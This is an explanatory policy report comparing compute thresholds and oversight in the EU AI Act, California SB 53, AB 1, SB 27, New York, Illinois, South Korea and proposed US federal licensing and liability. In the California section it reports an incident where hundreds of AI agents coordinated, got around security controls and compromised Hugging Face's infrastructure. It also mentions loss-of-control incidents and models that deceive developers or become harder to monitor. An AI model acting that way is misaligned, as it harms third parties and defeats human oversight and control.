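*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission used its new position to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

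An open letter that Uuk summarizes urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include three civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify compute figures and test results. The objection applies to both stages of the model layer, because a false compute figure could keep a model out of the layer and an overly favorable test result could place a model in too low a tier.

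The AI Office supervises an AI system if the company that built it, or another in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. They also supervise medical devices and other regulated products, so the triage tool would stay with a national authority even if the model's developer had built it. That authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model.

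The Omnibus also gives the AI Office authority over the AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT's search function. For these systems, the authorities start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. This should avoid some duplicate work, but the authorities need the company's consent to use information collected under one law to enforce the other.

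### Models first, uses later

EU lawmakers always meant the model rules to apply first, but the gap has grown. Under the original timetable, the rules for high-risk uses would have followed after 12 months and those for regulated products after 24. The Omnibus moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028, extending the gaps to 28 and 36 months.

The official reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The model layer needs less preparation because it covers few companies and has one supervisor. The high-risk layer needs standards for many kinds of products, outside bodies to assess them, and working authorities in 27 countries. A compute threshold is quick to set up for the same reason that it makes a good first filter, but setting it up quickly doesn't show that the later layers are ready.

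Until then, coverage is uneven. The Act already applies to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, if its developer released it after August 2025, but does not yet require the maker of a hiring tool to check for bias. Other laws fill part of the gap. The triage tool already has to pass a medical-device assessment before it reaches patients. A hiring tool needs no such assessment before sale, so a rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination and data protection law afterwards. For a few harms, the order of the layers hardly matters because the bans already apply.

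Model providers must already give other companies documentation that is partly meant to help those companies meet duties they don't yet have. A careful company can use the time before those duties begin to find out what the documentation is missing.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the delay only gives the EU more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, warns its members not to mistake the delay for a general slowdown, since the transparency duties and the AI Office's powers are already in force.

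The delay will also leave some high-risk systems exempt after the new dates arrive, because a system already on the market will be exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The exemption applies to the type of system, so a company that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to release products just before the rules start.

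Suppose suppliers replace or significantly redesign one in five of the hiring systems on the market each year, regardless of age. The rules would cover 20% of the systems a year after taking effect, and about 67% after five years. Products built on general-purpose models may lose the exemption sooner. When a developer retires the model behind the triage tool, the firm will have to switch to another one, and a national authority could well regard the switch as a significant design change.

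## How do US states and South Korea combine compute with other triggers?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. All three reserve most of their duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its extra conditions concern the technology and its dangers, not company size. The model behind the triage tool in the European example, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would be below the threshold in all four places.

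### California's SB 53

In September 2025, a year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn companies' voluntary commitments into public accountability.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations closes a small loophole, because chips can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

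If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and California's law applies. The law would not apply if California left out post-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024. The statute doesn't mention compute used to generate training text with another model, which the European Commission counts, so the same model could have a higher total under EU rules than under California's.

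The law's duties fall on developers, and on the most natural reading, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 9 × 10^25 of its own would not qualify. Under the EU's one-third test, it would normally become the provider of a new model, because it added more than a third of the original model's training compute (about 6.7 × 10^25 operations).

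A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It doesn't have to notify the state, though in the EU it would have to notify the Commission, and the statute doesn't provide for a public list of covered models. A developer can't avoid coverage by showing that its model is harmless, and the state can't add a dangerous model that is below the threshold.

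Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

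A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. In its transparency reports, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

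Capability thresholds also apply at this stage, and each company sets its own, as under the EU's Code of Practice. California requires less than the Code, because its statute doesn't require a tier higher than those the model has reached and no state official assesses whether the thresholds are sensible. The law penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

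The duties also concern only catastrophic risk, so they would not cover a model that treated a million job applicants unfairly. AGORA's text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

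The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a serious incident therefore breaks the law without risking that penalty. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.

### What the revenue test leaves out

The revenue test narrows the reach of the law's main duties, partly because the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is also a simple measure that accountants already check. Counting affiliates stops a wealthy group from avoiding the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

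The revenue test works badly for a company that spends heavily before it sells anything. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and have almost no revenue. It would have to meet the basic duties but would not need a framework. Using the previous year's revenue also causes a delay. A laboratory with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

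The bill's coverage shrank before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. To answer opponents, the bill's supporters raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

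The legislature acknowledged the resulting gap in a formal finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and recommend changes to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler favored compute for similar reasons. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments until June 1, 2026. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 until legislators vote to change it.

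### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law and replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

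Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act borrows many of its core obligations from the other two states. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that most of these obligations apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

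| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company test for most duties | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and a filing with a state office | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit |
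| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois is introducing its duties in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company that qualifies later will have 90 days before the audit duty applies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

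The New York and Illinois laws add duties and enforcers but cover hardly any developers that California's law doesn't, because all three states use the same compute and revenue tests. New York adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, and Illinois adds an outside check.

John Bailey defends this kind of law in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three statutes. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument is consistent with Heim and Koessler's matching principle, since publishing a framework is a light duty compared with a ban on release.

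*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the laws as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report lists which companies to cover as an open question of implementation. The text of SB 53 sets out the companies' role in much more detail than the government's checks. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model.

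### Rules beside the frontier laws

The same states have many AI rules that apply regardless of a model's training compute. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated employment decisions since October 2025. A 2024 California law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and the state's law on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, took effect in January 2026.

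California went further in its 2026 session. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) summarizes what the legislature passed. On September 10, Governor Newsom signed "Adam's Law", which requires companion chatbot operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. California therefore requires outside audits of companion chatbots for child safety, but not of frameworks for preventing biological attacks.

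Other bills from that session were still awaiting Governor Newsom's decision in mid-September. One would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and would require a person to corroborate the system's output if the employer relied on it primarily. Newsom had vetoed a different version the year before.

Three of the bills concern software in clinics. One would bar AI tools from independently doing work that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Another would require developers of software that advises clinicians to look for biased effects and reduce them. The third would protect health workers' freedom to override the software and stop its developers from using a worker's choice as a defense in a lawsuit. Tobey and colleagues also describe a bill against offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, which has the same title as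 a 2025 Illinois law.

New York City has required outside bias audits of employers' automated hiring tools since 2023. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, under an amendment to its Human Rights Act. Both rules apply regardless of model size, from a 50-parameter hiring model to a frontier model.

In California, little connects these rules with SB 53. Section 5 of SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those in other laws, so complying with one set doesn't excuse a company from the other. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which could include a health regulator. But these reports must concern critical safety incidents, which a tool that gives worse advice about women's heart attacks would almost never cause.

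A company that builds a clinical tool on an AI model can learn the model's intended uses and restrictions from the public transparency report. It has no right to the kind of technical documentation that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models. If California's bill on bias in clinical software became law, the company would have to check its tool for unfair effects, even though it might not be able to examine the model, the tool's most important component.

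### AB 1 and SB 27

On November 18, 2026, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On December 7, legislators introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and Senate Bill 27, which would limit how fast the largest developers can advance.

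AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses both bills. Its strongest duties would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). This spending test would cover the laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales. The bill would also cover companies with models between the two thresholds, which SB 53 does not now cover.

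The spending test should limit the burden as compute gets cheaper and more models pass 10^25. A university that trained one such model cheaply would have only the duties that apply to all frontier developers. But outsiders would find spending harder to check than revenue, because a company would have to decide which salaries and experiments count as frontier research and would have a reason to leave some out.

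Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes hundreds of agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure.

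The doubt comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model, or theft or alteration of its parameters, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack that breaks into servers but injures nobody could fall outside all of these categories.

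AB 1 would extend the definition to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, or one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not just before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

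SB 27 uses a higher company test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that a "very large frontier developer" would be one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and has spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. The spending includes compute and staff pay. Two limits would apply to these companies from April 1, 2027:

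- A cap on the share of a company's compute that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank.
- A waiting period after a company last changes a frontier model's parameters. During that time it could test the model, train it further, use it for safety and security work, and sell access to it, but could not use it to speed up its own frontier research. The bill leaves the length of this period blank too.

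From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. To take effect in April, the bill would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The new session starts in earnest on January 4, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026).

Under SB 27, crossing both thresholds would lead directly to a limit on the company's research, whether or not its models had failed a capability test, so compute would not serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler would normally object to basing such a heavy duty on so crude a proxy, but they make an exception for thresholds that only a few well-resourced companies exceed. In SB 27, the $1 billion test limits the rule to such companies, since many others will be able to afford a run of 10^25 operations.

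Supporters of the bill would say that a capability test may come too late if AI is already speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have endorsed a bill like this a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but that he now thinks the risk is worth taking. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon supports AB 1 but has doubts about capping a fraction of a company's compute.

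Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors, favor the bill but think its compute threshold is its main weakness. The waiting period and the cap cover only work on models above 10^25, and only spending on such models counts towards the $1 billion threshold. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on research and moves $600 million of it to smaller models. Its qualifying spending falls to $900 million, and both limits stop applying. If better methods let those smaller models do the same research, the company loses little. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25.

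They also worry that developers could count operations in whichever way makes their research share look smallest. Independent verification of the companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea put its compute tier, its rules for sensitive uses and its transparency duties into a single law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. The act applies to companies that develop AI or offer AI-based products and services. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees all three parts.

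Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute passes a level that the government sets by decree. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The implementing rules set the level at 10^26 operations and add two conditions that a system must also meet. It must use the most advanced technology of its time, and it must pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

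The added conditions make the tier more precise but harder to apply. A developer can calculate in advance whether training will exceed 10^26 operations, but may not know whether a system's risks are broad and serious until someone has tested it. A model can also leave the tier because newer ones overtake it.

When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the standard. Compute alone may not explain this, because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The ministry may have relied on the other two conditions, or it may not have accepted an outside estimate that the developer had not confirmed.

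A separate category, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that are used in fields listed in the Act and could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. These fields include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear power, transport, hiring, lending, public services, the assessment of schoolchildren and police analysis of biometric data. The operator of a high-impact system must manage the risks, protect users, arrange human oversight, keep records and, as far as technically possible, explain how the system reaches its results.

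Operators must decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, but they can ask the ministry to confirm. The ministry has read the category narrowly. Its officials suggested at the start that fully driverless vehicles were the main existing example, because in many other uses a person still makes the final decision. These duties might therefore not apply to a hiring tool that ranks applicants for a manager, even though hiring is on the list.

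The transparency duties apply much more widely, covering a small image generator in the same way as a frontier model. A company must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI. It must also label generated content, and make the label clear when images, sound or video could pass for real.

South Korea instead uses company size to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A company without an office in the country must appoint one if it meets any of several tests, such as global revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) or a million daily users in South Korea. Because meeting one test is enough, each test widens coverage. The representative gives the ministry a local contact, but the company's size doesn't bring its models into the safety tier.

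Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. They apply to companies that fail to give the advance notice, fail to appoint a representative or disobey a corrective order. A developer that neglected its duties under the compute tier would first receive an order and could be fined only for disobeying it. For a company that spends billions on training, the order and the publicity would matter much more than the fine.

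### Which developers the designs reach

The table applies the safety rules to four invented developers. The market leader trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, has $20 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion on frontier research. The funded laboratory trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion on research, but has only $50 million in revenue. The efficient company reached the frontier with 6 × 10^25 operations, has $2 billion in revenue and spends $600 million on research. The small laboratory distilled a capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations and spends $60 million on research. Each developer spends its whole research budget on its main model.

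| Developer | SB 53 | AB 1, if enacted | SB 27, if enacted | South Korea's safety tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | All duties | Strongest duties | Research cap and waiting period | Covered if it meets the other two conditions |
| Funded laboratory | Basic duties, no civil penalty | Strongest duties | Research cap and waiting period | Covered if it meets the other two conditions |
| Efficient company | None | Strongest duties | None | None |
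| Small laboratory | None | None | None | None |

New York and Illinois would treat the four much as SB 53 does. In every column, a developer must first pass a compute threshold, and the other tests can only exempt it from the strictest duties. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, which could bring in the small laboratory, but none of these laws or bills includes a similar power. AB 1 would widen coverage the most, because it lowers the compute threshold and replaces revenue with research spending. South Korea's tier is the narrowest as written, since even the market leader could fall outside it.

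## Should crossing the threshold lead to licensing, audits or liability?

California's SB 53 requires a company whose model passes 10^26 operations to publish documents about it, but gives no state official the power to stop its release. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed much stronger consequences, and the White House had already begun to use some without a new statute. These measures range from registration to licensing. The stricter ones need better evidence about the model, and they also differ in what happens to the model while the regulator gathers it.

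### From a register to a license

Registration is the lightest consequence. The developer tells the regulator who it is and which model has crossed the threshold, so a compute figure is enough to trigger registration. A regulator can also check the register against cloud companies' billing records to find unreported training runs.

Under a disclosure rule like California's, the developer publishes its safety plans and test results. The regulator doesn't have to show beforehand that the model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides which tests to run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing and following such plans, whereas a few years ago OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models.

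An outside auditor needs access to the company's records and a standard to compare them with. In a compliance audit like the one Illinois will require, the standard is the company's own plan, and a competent auditor can check most of it from documents and interviews. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder, because AI risk estimates are still unreliable.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants continued to hire their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Auditors chosen by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal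 limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say which mattered most, but lawmakers could adopt all of them for AI audits.

A power to block lets the government halt the training, release or use of a particular model. Companies can otherwise go ahead without permission, so officials have to find the danger and act in time. They need evidence about that model, such as a failed capability test or a serious incident, and a company that is able to comply. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND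 MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Neither power would help much once a developer had published a model's parameters, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies.

Unlike a power to block, a license requires the developer to supply evidence and wait for the regulator's approval before proceeding. Delay by a licensing authority may therefore keep a harmless model from the public, while delay in using a power to block may let a dangerous one reach it.

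It also matters whether developers need the license before training or before release. Before training, there is no model to test, so the authority can look only at the planned compute, the developer's security and track record, and tests of earlier models. Before release, the authority can test the finished model, but by then the company may have used it internally for months, or someone may have stolen it.

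Suppose a review takes a team six weeks and the agency has three teams. It can finish 26 reviews a year, so if developers submit 40 new models and major updates, 14 will still be waiting at the end of the year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release requirement is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can keep pace with every frontier release. The institute adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

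### Liability at any size

Courts don't need a first filter to choose which models to examine, because injured people bring cases to them. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A well-known American test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, regardless of the size of the training run. If a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected saving is $20 million, so a developer that left it out would probably be negligent.

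If liability began at 10^26 operations, someone injured by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have no claim, even if its developer had been reckless. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute thresholds should not be used in tort law.

Liability is a weak substitute for the other layers when the harm is very large. A company worth $3 billion that causes $50 billion in damage can pay at most 6% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The victim of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attackers used. Audits and incident reports could help by leaving records that a court can examine.

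Congress would have to decide whether a good audit should protect a company from lawsuits. A blanket safe harbor would make costs predictable, but a company with a favorable report would have much less reason to fix problems its auditor missed. The Institute for Security and Technology favors liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbor, because liability gives the other obligations consequences. It also warns that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable legal standard. As a compromise, Congress could let courts treat a good audit as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof.

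Several proposals would strengthen liability. A House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators had already discussed a duty of care for AI companies, along with a government power to block unsafe models and limits on state law (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That would suit a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer and no chance to negotiate protections.

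### The case for a license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for licensing frontier models. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to it, as did Sara Hooker, who later became a leading critic of compute thresholds. The paper starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, it is hard to make a released model reliably safe, and a model can spread quickly once others copy or steal it. In each case, a regulator that waits for harm may act too late.

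Their proposal was more cautious than its reputation suggests. They wanted safety standards first, then registration and reporting so that the regulator could see what developers were doing. They saw licensing as one way to enforce the standards, justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

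Regulators already approve new aircraft designs and new drugs before people use them. The case for licensing is stronger for AI models than for aircraft in one respect, because an aviation regulator can ground a faulty aircraft but nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are on the internet. It is weaker in another, because aircraft inspectors know a great deal about how metal cracks, while AI evaluators can't yet be sure that they have found everything a model can do.

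The first objection is that licensing attaches a heavy duty to a crude trigger, which violates Heim and Koessler's matching principle. This objection holds for a license that depends on compute alone. In the earlier invented example, a compute threshold flagged 46 models, 16 of them dangerous. A regulator that refused all 46 would keep 30 harmless models off the market. If it refused only those that failed a capability test, it would on average let through 28.5 of the harmless models, but also 1.6 of the dangerous ones.

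Under this design, crossing the compute threshold means only that a developer must apply for a license, and whether the developer gets one depends on the test. This addresses most of the first objection, but developers of the 30 harmless models would still have to wait, for a combined 900 days if each review took 30 days. The design also does nothing about the four dangerous models below the threshold, which would never need a license.

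Critics also fear that licensing would entrench large firms. A $5 million application would cost 0.025% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 10% for one earning $50 million. Large companies can also afford to help write the tests, and may write them around methods that only they use. Supporters correctly reply that the compute screen exempts most small developers, but a new company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to cross the threshold, and the leaders would most like to slow down that kind of competitor. Government-run tests with a fixed, income-based fee would reduce the problem.

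The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing first and leave the decision about licensing for later. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later oversight, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the government would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to civilization, welcomes the bill.

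The last common objection is that approval would be slow or political. That objection no longer depends on analogies with other industries, because in June 2026 the federal government began deciding which AI models could be released.

### Licensing without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies then had to design a framework through which a developer may voluntarily ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. Under the framework, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release.

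The order states that it does not create a mandatory license. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invokes no statute that authorizes licensing and Congress had not passed a new law. The journal expected courts to quickly stop any attempt to require permits without that authority.

The government found other ways to control releases. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was allowed to restore them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the initial ban on foreign users of Fable 5 chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Two weeks later, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, OpenAI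 confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that federal officials had vetted.

Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says the Trump administration's AI testing framework has resulted in a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describing the framework as voluntary "in name only". It says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

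The arrangement formally has a capability threshold and no compute threshold. That should make it a better guide to risk, at least for cyberattacks, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not stand out on a hacking benchmark. The export controls and the pressure on OpenAI came before the framework was ready, so officials apparently acted out of concern about particular models. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

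Developers can't plan around a classified test. A company preparing a run of 2 × 10^26 operations can work out that SB 53 will apply to it before it buys the chips, but it can't calculate whether its finished model will cross a classified line. It may not be able to promise customers a launch date or tell investors how long a review could last. Outsiders, meanwhile, can't check whether officials treat two equally capable models alike. An administration could delay a company it dislikes and say that the reasons are secret. Whether or not this happened to Anthropic or OpenAI, a rival or a later government might worry about it.

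Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so developers know whether the government will review their models. A compute threshold would suit this purpose well because it reveals nothing about the tests, which officials would still use to make their decisions.

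The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and voluntary cooperation was never likely to bring in Chinese developers. Stratfor warns that restrictions on American releases could slow US innovation and help those developers sell competing models. An open Chinese model could therefore become available to everyone before an American model of similar ability was approved.

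Outside audits fall under a separate set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire auditors. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to do so: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, so they may have to choose auditors up to a month before they know what the auditors will check. A developer that has not signed the accord has made none of these commitments, even if its model is just as capable.

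### What Congress is considering

The bills would give these powers a legal basis and, in most cases, more predictable limits. None had passed by early December 2026. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill took the main parts on frontier models from a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below.

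- A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a compliance audit every year.
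- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its risk management continuously.

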